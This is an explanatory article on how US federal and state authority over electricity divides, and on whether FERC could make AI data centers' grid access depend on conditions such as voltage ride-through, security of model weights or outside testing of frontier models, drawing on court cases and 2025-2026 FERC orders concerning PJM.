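# Federal and State Authority over Electricity: What It Lets a National Government Require of AI Data Centers

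## Who decides whether a data center gets electricity?

In the United States, no single authority decides who gets electricity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, regulates the transmission of power between states and wholesale sales, which are sales to buyers who will resell the power. State utility commissions regulate retail sales, which are sales to the customers who use the power, and the utilities that make them. States and localities decide where power plants, power lines and large buildings may go. Congress established most of this division in the Federal Power Act of 1935, when separate local monopolies supplied most electricity.

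Data centers, which are buildings full of computer servers, have made the division between federal and state authority matter in a new way. The largest ones train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models and can draw as much power as a city. A government worried about those models could try to make certain safety measures a condition of receiving electricity. This approach is attractive because a large AI site needs a continuous supply of power, which someone can withhold, whereas a computer chip is in the buyer's hands once it is sold.

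The difficulty is that a data center is usually a retail customer, and FERC does not regulate retail sales. Much therefore depends on which agency imposes a condition, on whom, and for what purpose. Three sample conditions make the problem concrete:

1. The site must stay connected through voltage dips. A fault on a power line, such as a lightning strike, can make the voltage nearby sag for a fraction of a second. If a very large data center reacts by switching to its backup supply, the grid suddenly has more generation than demand.
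2. The site must protect its computers and model weights against intrusion and theft. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.
3. The site's operator must submit its frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, to an outside body for testing.

The voltage rule concerns the grid. Security is less closely connected to it. An intruder who controlled the site's power draw might disturb the grid, but one who only copied the model's weights would not. Model testing has almost no connection to the grid. Electricity regulators get their powers from statutes about electricity, so how closely a requirement relates to the grid will affect whether they can impose it.

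### From application to energized service

If a company built a 500 MW AI campus in northern Virginia, the campus would use about as much power at full load as 400,000 average American homes. Northern Virginia is in the territory of PJM, the largest of the regional grid operators, which run the transmission system and power markets over wide areas. PJM covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia.

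The company first needs a site, and the county decides whether its zoning allows a data center there. FERC takes no part in that decision. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM and its transmission owners in June 2026, lists siting and construction of large-load projects among the matters that states will continue to regulate. A "large load" is a very large electricity customer, and FERC suggested a threshold of 50 MW, a tenth the size of this campus.

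Next the company applies for service from the local utility, here Virginia Electric and Power Company, which trades as Dominion. The terms come from Dominion's retail tariff, the filed document that sets its rates and conditions, and from a service agreement for the site. Virginia's utility commission, the State Corporation Commission, regulates both. State law also determines whether anyone other than Dominion may sell electricity to the campus. A utility with its own territory must usually serve any customer there who meets the tariff's conditions, so Dominion could not refuse the campus because it disliked the operator's approach to AI safety unless the tariff or the law behind it were changed first. The company that signs the service agreement may be only a landlord, with the AI developer as its tenant.

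Engineers must then find out whether the grid can carry another 500 MW. In PJM, as FERC described the process, the company asks the transmission owner, which is also Dominion here, for a physical connection. Each transmission owner has its own procedures. If the campus takes ordinary retail service, Dominion studies the new demand in its local transmission planning and notifies PJM that it is adding load to the transmission service it already buys. If local lines or substations can't handle the new demand, Dominion plans upgrades and presents them for comment, and PJM checks only that they wouldn't harm the wider system. Customers in Dominion's zone pay for those local upgrades.

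PJM includes larger transmission needs in its regional plan, and customers in other states then help pay for them. For the main regional facilities, PJM divides half of the cost among all its zones by their share of demand and assigns the other half using a power-flow model. Buckeye, an Ohio cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of demand growth in Dominion's zone, largely from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

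Federal authority begins with this study. FERC regulates the terms of interstate transmission service, and in its June order it claimed exclusive authority over the process for studying whether the system can provide that service and what upgrades it needs. But the buyer of the service is normally Dominion, not the campus. PJM's tariff calls a party entitled to buy transmission an Eligible Customer, and whether the campus qualifies depends mainly on whether its bill bundles transmission with electricity.

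If the study calls for a new high-voltage line, the state decides whether and where Dominion may build it. The state also makes that decision for a new power plant. FERC can approve the rates that recover the cost of the line, but it does not ordinarily issue the permit to build it.

Dominion must also have enough power to sell. It runs its own plants and trades in PJM's wholesale markets, whose rules need FERC's approval. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by about 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW. In January 2026 the governors of all 13 states called on PJM to buy extra capacity through a special "backstop" auction. They wanted the cost charged to the suppliers of new data centers that had neither brought their own capacity nor agreed to accept power cuts. The governors could not order PJM to do this. PJM took a backstop plan to FERC, which approved only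 part of it because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM delayed the auction (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess' as country's largest grid operator delays power auction*).

PJM's authority to refuse the campus is doubtful, even if there is not enough power to serve it. PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may add large data centers only when it has both the lines and the generating capacity to serve them reliably. FERC denied the complaint because the monitor had not shown that PJM's tariff was unjust or that PJM was breaking any rule, according to *FERC Denies PJM LL Complaint* (2026), a summary from New York's reliability council, NYSRC. PJM later proposed to curtail large loads that came without matching new generation. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of that plan, partly because it intruded on state jurisdiction, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC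 rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. The issue now rests largely with the states, according to *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers During Shortfalls* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) also writes mandatory reliability standards under FERC's oversight. These have traditionally bound the companies that own and run the grid, not their customers. PJM's tariff could in principle add requirements. In June, FERC was concerned that the tariff had no ride-through requirements (rules for staying connected through disturbances) and no provision for PJM to disconnect a large load remotely when reliability requires it.

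Finally, Dominion closes the breakers and the campus has power. The utility can cut the power by opening them again, but it needs a legal reason, which for a retail customer will usually come from the state.

### The case that split the authority

The division between federal and state authority over electricity began with an unprofitable contract. In 1917 the Narragansett Electric Lighting Company of Providence, Rhode Island, agreed to supply the Attleboro Steam & Electric Company, just over the border in Massachusetts, at a set rate for twenty years. Narragansett delivered the current at the state line, and Attleboro dismantled its own generating plant. By 1924 Narragansett was losing money on the contract, so it filed a higher rate with the Rhode Island utility commission that applied only to Attleboro. The commission put the new rate into effect, reasoning that the losses would hurt Narragansett's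 service to its other customers.

In *Public Utilities Commission of Rhode Island v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Company*, Justice Sanford (1927) held for the Supreme Court that Rhode Island had no power to set the rate for the Attleboro sale. The electricity was sold for resale, so the Court followed an earlier case that barred Missouri from setting the price of out-of-state gas that a pipeline sold to distributors for resale. Another case had allowed New York to regulate the price of Pennsylvania gas that a company piped in and sold to consumers in a New York city, because supplying local consumers was a local business. Rhode Island's rate order placed a "direct burden" on interstate commerce, which the Constitution's commerce clause forbade whatever the order's purpose.

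Sanford also argued that if Rhode Island could raise the rate to protect Narragansett's customers at home, Massachusetts could lower it to protect Attleboro's. Because both states had an interest in the price, neither could be trusted to set it, and any regulation would have to come from Congress.

Justice Brandeis dissented. He pointed out that Attleboro took less than 3% of Narragansett's output and that the company had over 70,000 customers in Rhode Island, and he thought the problem was essentially local. Congress had passed no law on the subject, and he did not accept that preventing price discrimination obstructed commerce at all.

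Because Congress had passed no law, the ruling left interstate wholesale sales without a regulator, which became known as the Attleboro gap. Sanford's concern still applies today. For example, Virginia may want the new campus and its tax revenue, while customers in Ohio pay for part of the transmission.

### What section 201(b) grants and what it reserves

Congress filled the gap in 1935 with the Federal Power Act, which gave the new powers to the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor. The central provision is section 201(b), now codified in the U.S. Code section titled *Declaration of policy; application of subchapter*. Its first paragraph has two sentences, one about activities and one about facilities, and each grants federal authority and then limits it.

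| Words of section 201(b)(1) | Effect | In the Virginia example |
|---|---|---|
| "the transmission of electric energy in interstate commerce" | Grants authority to FERC | The transmission service that Dominion uses to serve the campus |
| "the sale of electric energy at wholesale in interstate commerce" | Grants authority to FERC | Dominion's trades in PJM's markets |
| "any other sale of electric energy" | Keeps retail sales outside the federal grant | Dominion's sale to the campus |
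| "exportation of hydroelectric energy" across a state line | Preserves the authority that states already exercised in 1935 | No bearing |
| "all facilities for such transmission or sale" | Grants authority to FERC | The high-voltage lines |
| "facilities used for the generation of electric energy" | Reserves them from FERC | New power plants |
| "facilities used in local distribution" | Reserves them from FERC | Lower-voltage local lines, if the campus uses any |
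| facilities "only for the transmission of electric energy in intrastate commerce" | Reserves them from FERC | Little bearing in Virginia; important in most of Texas |
| facilities for transmitting energy "consumed wholly by the transmitter" | Reserves them from FERC | Possibly a private line from the company's own plant to its own servers |

The reservations for facilities apply "except as specifically provided" elsewhere in the relevant parts of the Act. The reservation for retail sales also has an exception, in paragraph 201(b)(2), which lists later sections that apply to otherwise exempt bodies for limited purposes, including the section on reliability standards. But complying with an order under one of the listed sections does not bring a company under FERC's authority for anything else.

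Two definitions place the campus under state authority. A wholesale sale is a sale "to any person for resale", but the campus consumes the electricity it buys. A "public utility", the main kind of company that FERC regulates, owns or operates facilities within FERC's jurisdiction, and a data center that merely takes power from the grid has none. A campus that sold surplus power from its own plant to resellers would be making wholesale sales and could fall under FERC's jurisdiction.

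Even within federal jurisdiction, FERC has a specific task. Sections 205 and 206 of the Act forbid unreasonable rates and undue discrimination in the sales and transmission that FERC regulates, and direct FERC to correct them. FERC may also regulate practices that *directly* affect those rates. A duty to ride through voltage dips can fit this scheme as a term of reliable transmission service, but a duty to test AI models is much harder to describe as a matter of electricity rates.

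### Bundled and unbundled service

In 1935 almost every customer paid a single charge for power and delivery, an arrangement called bundled service. With unbundled service, the customer buys power from one seller, who may compete with the local utility, and pays separately for its transmission. The sale is then retail but the transmission is interstate, so section 201(b) seems to support both state and federal authority.

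In Order No. 888, issued in 1996, FERC found that utilities were using their ownership of transmission lines to shut out competing sellers, either by refusing to carry their power or by carrying it on worse terms. It ordered utilities to state separate wholesale rates for generation and transmission, and to carry their own wholesale power under the same tariff that applied to everyone else. FERC also extended open access to unbundled retail customers. Where a state required unbundled service or a utility offered it voluntarily, the customer had to take transmission under a tariff on file with FERC. FERC did not apply these requirements to bundled retail service.

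New York and other states sued because they thought FERC had gone too far, and the energy trader Enron sued because it thought FERC had not gone far enough. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both challenges in *New York v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2002).

The Court ruled unanimously against New York. Congress had limited FERC's authority over *sales* to wholesale transactions, but it had put no such limit on *transmission*. Outside Hawaii, Alaska and most of Texas, transmission over the grid is interstate even when a plant and its customer are in the same state, because electricity that enters the grid joins a pool that constantly moves across state lines. New York relied on section 201(a), where Congress declared that federal regulation should extend only to matters the states do not regulate. The Court treated this as a statement of policy that could not cancel a specific grant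 of power. It also refused to presume against preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. That presumption helps decide whether a particular state law must yield to federal authority. The question here was how much power Congress had given FERC, so the Court read the statute without a presumption either way.

The justices rejected Enron's challenge six to three. The majority held that FERC could reasonably leave bundled transmission to the states, since it had set out to fix the wholesale market and thought its remedy sufficient. They did not decide whether FERC had the power to regulate bundled retail transmission, but suggested that if FERC investigated and found undue discrimination in the retail market, the remedy might well include regulating it. Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Scalia and Kennedy, disagreed. He wrote that FERC has jurisdiction over all interstate transmission,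 whatever kind of sale it accompanies, and that its reasons for holding back were inadequate.

FERC's authority is more firmly limited over local distribution lines. In *Detroit Edison v. FERC*, Judge Sentelle (2003), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, held that FERC had exceeded its jurisdiction by accepting a tariff that let retail customers take distribution service on federal terms. This limit protects state authority less for AI campuses than for ordinary customers, because a 500 MW site would normally connect to high-voltage transmission lines. For such a site, states rely mainly on their authority over the retail sale.

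How directly FERC can regulate the Virginia campus therefore depends on whether the campus buys bundled or unbundled service. With bundled service, Dominion is the Eligible Customer, and federal terms of transmission service apply to the campus only through Dominion. With unbundled service, the campus can be an Eligible Customer itself, and a tariff on file with FERC would apply to it directly. But under PJM's tariff, a retail customer gets that status only if the state requires unbundled service or the utility offers it voluntarily, so FERC cannot confer it simply because it wants to regulate data centers.

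It has been unresolved since 2002 whether FERC could skip that step and regulate the transmission inside a bundled bill. FERC has not tried to settle the question in its recent work on large loads. Its June 2026 orders to the grid operators rested on its established authority over transmission service, and the law firm White & Case noted that FERC expressly declined to assert any new jurisdiction over the connection of large loads. The grid operators responded with proposals in November, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026).

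## How much of a data center's grid connection does FERC control?

FERC controls the terms on which the transmission system carries power toward a data center. Since June 2026, it has also claimed exclusive authority over the engineering study that comes before that service. It has not claimed authority over the connection itself, meaning the terms on which a retail customer's equipment joins the grid, although the Energy Secretary asked it to in October 2025. The present boundary emerged from the dispute that followed, which is ongoing.

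### The Energy Secretary's proposal

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal under section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, the 1977 law that created both the department and FERC. Section 403 lets the Secretary propose a rule on a matter within FERC's jurisdiction and set a reasonable deadline for FERC to act, but only FERC can adopt the rule. In 2017, Secretary Rick Perry used the same section to propose extra payments for coal and nuclear plants that kept fuel on site. FERC unanimously rejected his proposal, even though the same president had appointed Perry and most of the commissioners.

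Wright's proposal was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early document used to pose questions before an agency drafts a rule. In it, he asked FERC to standardize the procedures and agreements for connecting loads above 20 MW to the interstate transmission system. The questions listed in FERC's summary include whether customers who agree to curtail their use should get faster studies, perhaps within 60 days, and whether large loads should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. The department also wanted utilities to study loads and power plants together, because a data center beside a new plant may need fewer upgrades than the two would separately.

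The department based its legal theory on FERC's treatment of power plants. FERC regards a generator's connection to the transmission grid as part of transmission service, and in 2003 it standardized the procedures and contracts for those connections. Without such rules, a utility that owned both wires and plants could delay connecting its competitors' plants. The department reasoned that a large load's connection to the same grid is also part of interstate transmission, and that FERC could regulate it without regulating the retail sale of electricity.

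State regulators objected that the comparison fails. A power plant connects to the grid to sell at wholesale, which FERC regulates, whereas a data center connects to buy at retail. A utility's duty to connect a customer is part of its duty under state law to serve that customer. On this view, an agency that controlled the connection would control a step that every retail sale depends on. The national association of state utility commissioners also told FERC in April 2026 what states were already doing about large loads.

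Both sides can point to section 201(b), which gives FERC authority over transmission but not retail sales, and doesn't mention connections. FERC did not choose between the two readings. On April 16, 2026, it agreed with Wright that reform was urgent and said it would act. In June it acted through the grid operators' tariffs instead of writing the national rule he had proposed.

### Two ways to change a tariff

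The Federal Power Act provides two routes for changing a tariff, which differ in who starts the process and who bears the burden of proof. Under section 205, a utility or grid operator files new terms, normally at least 60 days before they take effect, and must show that they are just and reasonable. FERC can accept them, reject them, or suspend them for up to five months while it investigates. It can't replace them with its own scheme unless the filer consents.

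PJM's backstop auction went through this process. FERC found the auction's core design just and reasonable on September 29 but suspended the plan until February 28, 2027, and ordered a paper hearing on who would pay (Gayed 2026, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*).

Whoever holds the right to file under section 205 therefore sets the agenda. In *Atlantic City Electric v. FERC* (2002), the federal appeals court in Washington held that FERC could not make utilities surrender that right. States don't have it. A proposal to share filing rights among the states, PJM and its transmission owners reached FERC in 2026. In *States cannot be granted filing rights under Section 205*, former FERC chairman Kelliher (2026) urged the agency to reject the proposal, arguing that the Act rules it out. If he is right, a governor who wanted a new condition for data centers in PJM's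 tariff would have to persuade PJM or the transmission owners to file it.

Section 206 lets FERC change existing terms, either on its own initiative or in response to a complaint. FERC must first find that the existing terms are unjust, unreasonable, or unduly discriminatory or preferential before it can replace them. Perry's proposal failed because FERC did not find that the existing tariffs were unlawful. The market monitor's complaint about large loads, which grew out of its earlier proposal for a large-load queue, failed for the same reason, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*.

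FERC can use section 206 to encourage filings under section 205. In a show-cause order, it announces a preliminary finding that a tariff looks unlawful and tells the company to defend the tariff or explain how to fix it. The company often prefers to write the new terms itself, which it can do in a section 205 filing. In June, FERC Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the grid operators did not find them, which he described "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

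The first step of section 206 is harder to meet for some of the three sample conditions than for others. FERC could find a tariff unreasonable because it lets a huge load drop off the grid during a voltage dip. It would have more trouble finding a tariff unreasonable because it lacks site security requirements. To require outside testing of AI models this way, FERC would have to find a transmission tariff unlawful because it does not mention AI models.

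### Data centers beside power plants

FERC first worked out its approach to large loads in a dispute about co-location. A co-located load connects to a power plant's equipment on the plant's side of its connection to the grid. Developers like the arrangement because the power is already there. But most of these sites still rely on the grid, for example when the plant shuts down for repairs, and other customers may pay for that support.

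In February 2025, FERC opened a section 206 proceeding on how PJM treated co-located loads. On December 18, in its *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), FERC found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable because it did not state clearly enough the terms for generators serving these loads and for the Eligible Customers buying transmission for them. FERC ordered PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service.

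Suppose a 500 MW campus sits beside a nuclear plant of the same size. With ordinary network service, the campus has the same right to draw on the grid as any other customer, and its Eligible Customer pays accordingly. The new firm contract demand service lets the Eligible Customer reserve a smaller amount, say 100 MW, and the campus must then keep its withdrawals within that limit. With non-firm contract demand service, the campus can draw on the grid only when the system has spare capacity. A campus that wants full network service but is waiting for upgrades can use an interim, non-firm form of it.

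Commissioner David Rosner supported the order because it tied payment to use. He wrote in *Commissioner Rosner's Concurrence, PJM Co-Location* that a load and its generator benefit from the grid, and should pay for that benefit, unless they disconnect from it completely. FERC applied similar reasoning to customers with their own generation behind the meter. PJM's rules let these customers subtract that generation from the demand they were charged for, and FERC found those rules no longer reasonable for the largest customers.

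PJM's first attempt to comply only partly succeeded. On April 16, 2026, FERC rejected the definition of co-located load that PJM had substituted for FERC's own, according to the law firm Willkie's summary, *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026). FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), issued on June 18, revised parts of the December decision and settled many of the rates and terms of the new services. It also addressed control and protection equipment, curtailment procedures, and penalties.

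FERC has more authority over these sites than over an ordinary campus. The power plant is itself a customer in PJM's federally regulated connection process, and PJM must require a plant serving a co-located load to specify the Eligible Customer for that load, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025) explains. Federal terms can therefore cover the equipment through which the data center gets its power. But the plant's sale to the data center may still be a retail sale, and FERC acknowledged that states decide who may make retail sales.

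The law firm Blank Rome (2026) thought the PJM orders might be a "harbinger" of FERC's approach in the other regions. FERC turned to those regions the same day.

### What FERC claimed in June 2026

The second set of decisions on June 18 were six show-cause orders, one for each regional grid operator under FERC's jurisdiction. In *Commissioner Rosner's Remarks, Large Load Show Cause Orders*, Rosner (2026) described them as opening a dialogue with each operator. The orders gave the Trump administration less than it had wanted but kept the grid operators on a "short leash", in the words of Sorg and Paullin (2026) in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*.

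The PJM order covers loads that are not co-located. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kilovolts. The voltage threshold excludes most local distribution lines, where FERC's authority is weakest.

FERC's main complaint was that PJM's tariff does not explain how PJM and the transmission owners will study large loads promptly, which FERC took to mean in 60 to 90 days. The transmission owners already do these studies, but FERC reasoned that when the tariff omits the method, companies argue about delays and upgrades, developers file speculative or duplicate requests, and engineers may miss risks specific to data centers. FERC also asked about terms for flexible loads, power plants near large loads, and recovering the cost of upgrades.

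FERC's preliminary finding applies even to bundled service. FERC defined transmission service "on behalf of large loads" to include cases where a utility with network service reports a large load as part of its growing demand. The 500 MW campus in Virginia would meet that definition when Dominion added it to its forecast, although the campus would buy no transmission.

FERC set out its legal argument in paragraphs 44 to 49 of the order. It conceded that it has only the powers Congress gave it, but these include authority over interstate transmission. Before a utility can get transmission service for a large load, someone must study whether the system can carry the extra power and what upgrades it needs. The cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates, so the study directly affects rates that FERC regulates. FERC therefore concluded that it has exclusive authority to make sure the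 study process is reasonable.

| Matter | FERC's position in the PJM order | In the Virginia example |
|---|---|---|
| How PJM and transmission owners study service for a large load | Exclusively federal | FERC can require clear methods and deadlines for the study of Dominion's added demand |
| Rates and terms of interstate transmission | Exclusively federal | Dominion takes the service and passes on its costs |
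| Specific terms of retail sales | State | Virginia's commission regulates the deal between Dominion and the campus |
| Who may sell at retail | State | Virginia law determines whether the campus can use another supplier |
| Siting and construction of the project | State | The county and the state decide whether and where the company may build |
| Other aspects of adding large loads | Undecided | Dominion's own procedures still govern the physical connection |

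The last row contains the question Wright had asked. FERC wrote that it "need not comprehensively address" its jurisdiction over other aspects of large loads "at this time". It could still claim jurisdiction over the connection itself later, but nobody can cite the June order as authority for that claim.

Even where FERC has exclusive authority, a data center may never deal with the agency directly. For example, FERC proposed a standard agreement for recovering upgrade costs, but the parties would be PJM, the transmission owner and the Eligible Customer, so Dominion, not the campus, would sign it. To pass the cost or any other duty on to the campus, Dominion would need a retail tariff or contract that the state allows. The same is true of operating requirements such as ride-through, which FERC suggested might belong in service agreements with Eligible Customers.

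Consumer advocates thought FERC had used too little of its power over costs. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that advocates from five states said the PJM order failed to address how PJM allocates the cost of network upgrades among its customers.

### The "directly affecting" test

FERC's claim to the study depends on its power over practices "affecting" the rates it regulates. Read literally, "affecting" could cover almost anything, because almost every part of the economy has some influence on the price of electricity. The Supreme Court limited the word's reach in *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), usually called *EPSA*.

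The case concerned demand response, in which electricity users get paid to cut their consumption when power is scarce. FERC had required grid operators to pay these users the same wholesale price as generators whenever that would save buyers money overall. A trade association of power producers sued, arguing that FERC was really regulating retail customers, since it was having them paid not to buy power at retail.

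The Court upheld FERC's rule by six votes to two. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, found that the practice *directly* affected wholesale rates, because offers to use less power compete with offers to generate more and so help to set the wholesale price. Fuel, labor and steel also affect that price, but only indirectly, so FERC can't regulate those markets. FERC also may not regulate retail sales, however strongly they affect wholesale rates. The Court held that the rule didn't do this, because it set only a wholesale payment, and any resulting change in retail purchases was a side effect. FERC had also let each state bar its own customers from taking part.

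Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented, arguing that paying a retail customer not to buy electricity amounts to regulating the retail price, whatever FERC calls the payment.

FERC has a strong case on Kagan's first question because the study process determines which upgrades the system needs, and their cost goes straight into transmission rates. FERC reasoned similarly about regional transmission planning in 2011, and the appeals court in Washington upheld the resulting rules in 2014.

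The second question is closer. The speed of a study affects when a retail customer gets power, so the states could argue that FERC has taken over part of retail service. But under *EPSA*, FERC's rules can have large effects on retail customers if what FERC regulates is itself federal. FERC's best answer is that it is regulating what PJM and Dominion do to the transmission system, not whether Dominion serves the campus or at what price. Four months later, FERC found that PJM had gone beyond transmission and into retail service.

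### Why FERC rejected PJM's curtailment plan

In its June order, FERC also asked PJM how it would find enough generation for new large loads, and gave it 30 days to report. PJM's July auction for 2028/29 bought 138,318 MW of capacity, 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, according to Gayed. On August 13, PJM filed a plan under which new data centers would either bring their own supply or be the first to lose power in a shortage.

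The plan applied to sites of 50 MW or more. Under PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026), any demand not in service by June 1, 2027, would count as new, including later growth at an existing site. A customer could offset new demand with new generating capacity, and PJM would put the rest on Interim Resource Adequacy Service. If the Virginia campus were using 200 MW by the deadline and later grew to 500 MW, 300 MW would count as new. If it brought 100 MW of new capacity, the remaining 200 MW of new demand would fall under the interim service.

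According to the American Public Power Association, when supplies ran dangerously low, PJM would tell utilities to cut or transfer this demand before they took any step that would shut off traditional customers. PJM would also stop buying capacity for these loads, starting with its auction for 2029/30. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) presented the service as a way for data centers to connect without making everyone else's power less reliable.

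FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026, and its first ground was jurisdiction. In a passage that Gayed quotes, FERC wrote that several provisions seemed to "place obligations directly on eligible new large loads", most of which are retail customers. The plan would also "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". The Federal Power Act leaves retail sales "to the states alone", according to the order, as quoted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

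PJM's plan failed even though much of it worked through utilities, which could register the large loads and would receive the notice to cut them. Grid operators can already tell a utility to reduce demand by a certain amount in an emergency, and the utility then decides which customers to cut, subject to state rules. PJM wanted to make that choice in a federal tariff instead.

FERC had approved the new services for co-located loads, which also involve curtailment. Those services limit access to the *transmission system*, and an Eligible Customer can choose ordinary network service instead. The interim service would have applied automatically, based on a site's size, starting date and lack of new capacity, and its purpose was to ration power during a shortage of *generation*. FERC can regulate how much grid access a buyer of transmission has reserved, but states decide which retail customers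 go without power in a shortage.

The second ground was discrimination. Howland reports this one more tentatively than the first, writing that FERC said the plan "may be discriminatory". Under the Act, discrimination is undue when a tariff treats similar customers differently without a good enough reason. PJM's plan would have treated two identical campuses differently if one opened in May 2027 and the other in July, even though both would strain the system equally during a heat wave. PJM could reply that it had a reason for the difference, because the later campus arrived when the region was already short of capacity.

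PJM might fix the undue discrimination by collecting better evidence or by defining the class of customers differently. Neither change would solve the jurisdictional problem, because even a fair plan would still decide which retail customers to cut. To solve that, PJM would have to turn the plan into a rule about transmission or wholesale supply, or ask the states to adopt it. *Strike Two* (2026), from the trade publication Marcellus Drilling News, attributes FERC's rejection of the plan mostly to the states' authority.

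This reasoning would make it hard to use a grid operator's tariff to enforce AI safety. If PJM proposed to cut power to any campus whose operator refused outside testing of its models, PJM would again be choosing which retail customers lose service, and with less justification, since the October plan responded to a shortage of electricity. A ride-through requirement has a better chance, because PJM could make it a condition of the transmission service that Dominion buys and leave Dominion to get the campus to comply.

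FERC did accept two small parts of the plan: the 50 MW definition and a registry of large loads, which took effect on October 12. The registry gives PJM a record of the largest sites in its region but sets no rules for how they operate. A government would need such a record under almost any scheme for regulating data centers through their power supply.

### The November filings and the open questions

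The June orders gave the grid operators 60 days to respond and let them request a pause of up to 90 more days, which would have ended in mid-November. On November 17, Howland reported that the operators had filed their proposals. PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a one-year review. Other grid operators focused on flexible loads, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and cost transparency.

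PJM's idea follows Wright's suggestion of joint studies, which could show that a new plant and a new data center need fewer upgrades together than apart. But a data center that has to wait for the whole review will wait several times longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind. The rules on bringing capacity carry a different risk. After October 9, a grid operator would be safer offering Eligible Customers a choice of services than imposing a duty on the data centers behind them.

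FERC must now judge these proposals, and the standard depends on how each operator filed. An operator that filed under section 205 has to show only that its terms are reasonable, even if FERC would have preferred others. If an operator only answered the show-cause order, FERC can impose a replacement, but it must first finalize its preliminary finding that the tariff is unlawful.

A party must ask FERC for rehearing before it can go to a federal appeals court, and courts don't normally review an order that only opens an investigation. Courts are therefore unlikely to fully test FERC's claim to exclusive authority over studies until it issues final orders. The co-location case is further along. Utilities including Exelon and FirstEnergy sought rehearing in January 2026, and FERC's June decision addressed disputes that included its jurisdiction over retail backup service and over generation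 behind a retail customer's meter. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so judges must now decide for themselves what the Federal Power Act means.

The six orders also leave out the parts of the country without a regional grid operator, including most of the Southeast and much of the West. Utilities there run their own transmission systems under their own tariffs. FERC has dealt with large loads in some of these areas through individual cases, such as one involving Duke Energy Carolinas, but it has not subjected these utilities to anything like the June proceedings. The docket that Wright's proposal opened covers the whole interstate grid, and FERC's page still listed it as open for comment in late July 2026. FERC could use that docket to propose a general rule for these utilities under section 206. It would then have to decide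 how far to go beyond the study process and whether to claim jurisdiction over the connection itself.

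## Could FERC make AI safety a term of grid access?

If FERC claimed authority over the connection itself and the courts agreed, FERC could set the terms on which a 500 MW campus joins the grid. But each term would still have to serve a purpose that Congress gave the agency, and the Federal Power Act is about electricity. Civil rights groups ran into this limit in the 1970s, when they asked FERC's predecessor to use its power over utilities to fight discrimination in hiring.

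### The civil rights petition

In 1972, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and other groups asked the Federal Power Commission for a rule on equal employment. The rule would have required electric utilities and gas companies to adopt affirmative action programs, and it would have let people who believed a company had discriminated against them complain to the commission.

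The commission refused. It saw its work as economic regulation and found no "necessary nexus" between that work and how utilities hired. It had already faced the issue in a case about one utility. Its lawyer later told the Supreme Court that in that case the commission had considered whether "economic regulatory laws could be used as an enforcement strategy" and concluded that they could not.

The federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the commission could not run utilities' personnel policies, but held that it could consider proven discrimination when it reviewed rates or granted licenses. The commission and the NAACP both appealed, which led to the Supreme Court's decision in *NAACP v. FPC* (1976).

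Justice Stewart, writing for seven of the eight justices who took part, accepted that ending discrimination was an important national goal and that Congress could have told the commission to pursue it. The question was whether Congress had done so. The NAACP relied on the Act's statement that the business of transmitting and selling electricity is "affected with a public interest". It argued that ending discrimination is in the public interest, so the commission should be able to require it. Stewart replied that these words are "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare" and take their meaning from the purposes of the statute. The main purpose here was to encourage plentiful supplies of electricity and gas at reasonable prices.

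He left the commission one way to act. Because it must keep rates just and reasonable, it must stop utilities from charging customers for illegal, duplicative or unnecessary labor costs. If a court orders a utility to give back pay to workers it wrongly turned away, the utility pays twice for work done once, and the commission should keep the extra payment out of the utility's rates. This applies only to costs that a court or a responsible agency has quantified or could quantify. The appeals court had listed six kinds of cost. Justice Powell wrote separately to warn that three of them, including the inefficiency of workers demoralized by discrimination, were too speculative to use.

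Chief Justice Burger agreed only with the result. He stressed that Congress had already assigned the regulation of job discrimination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and he thought a second regulator would bring conflicting commands and delay.

### From hiring to AI safety

A rule that made grid access depend on outside testing of AI models would have the same defect as the rule the NAACP wanted. Its goal may be important, and Congress could authorize it, but neither point gives FERC the power to issue it. The legal case for the AI rule would be weaker in one respect, because the NAACP wanted to regulate companies that the commission already regulated and whose labor costs went into the rates it set. An AI developer is a utility's customer, or that customer's tenant, and the cost of its safety program doesn't enter electricity rates.

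Burger's objection is weaker here. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models by agreement with their developers, so a mandatory FERC program would fill a gap more than it would duplicate another agency's enforcement. But that gap does not give FERC the authority to fill it, even if FERC is the agency best placed to do so.

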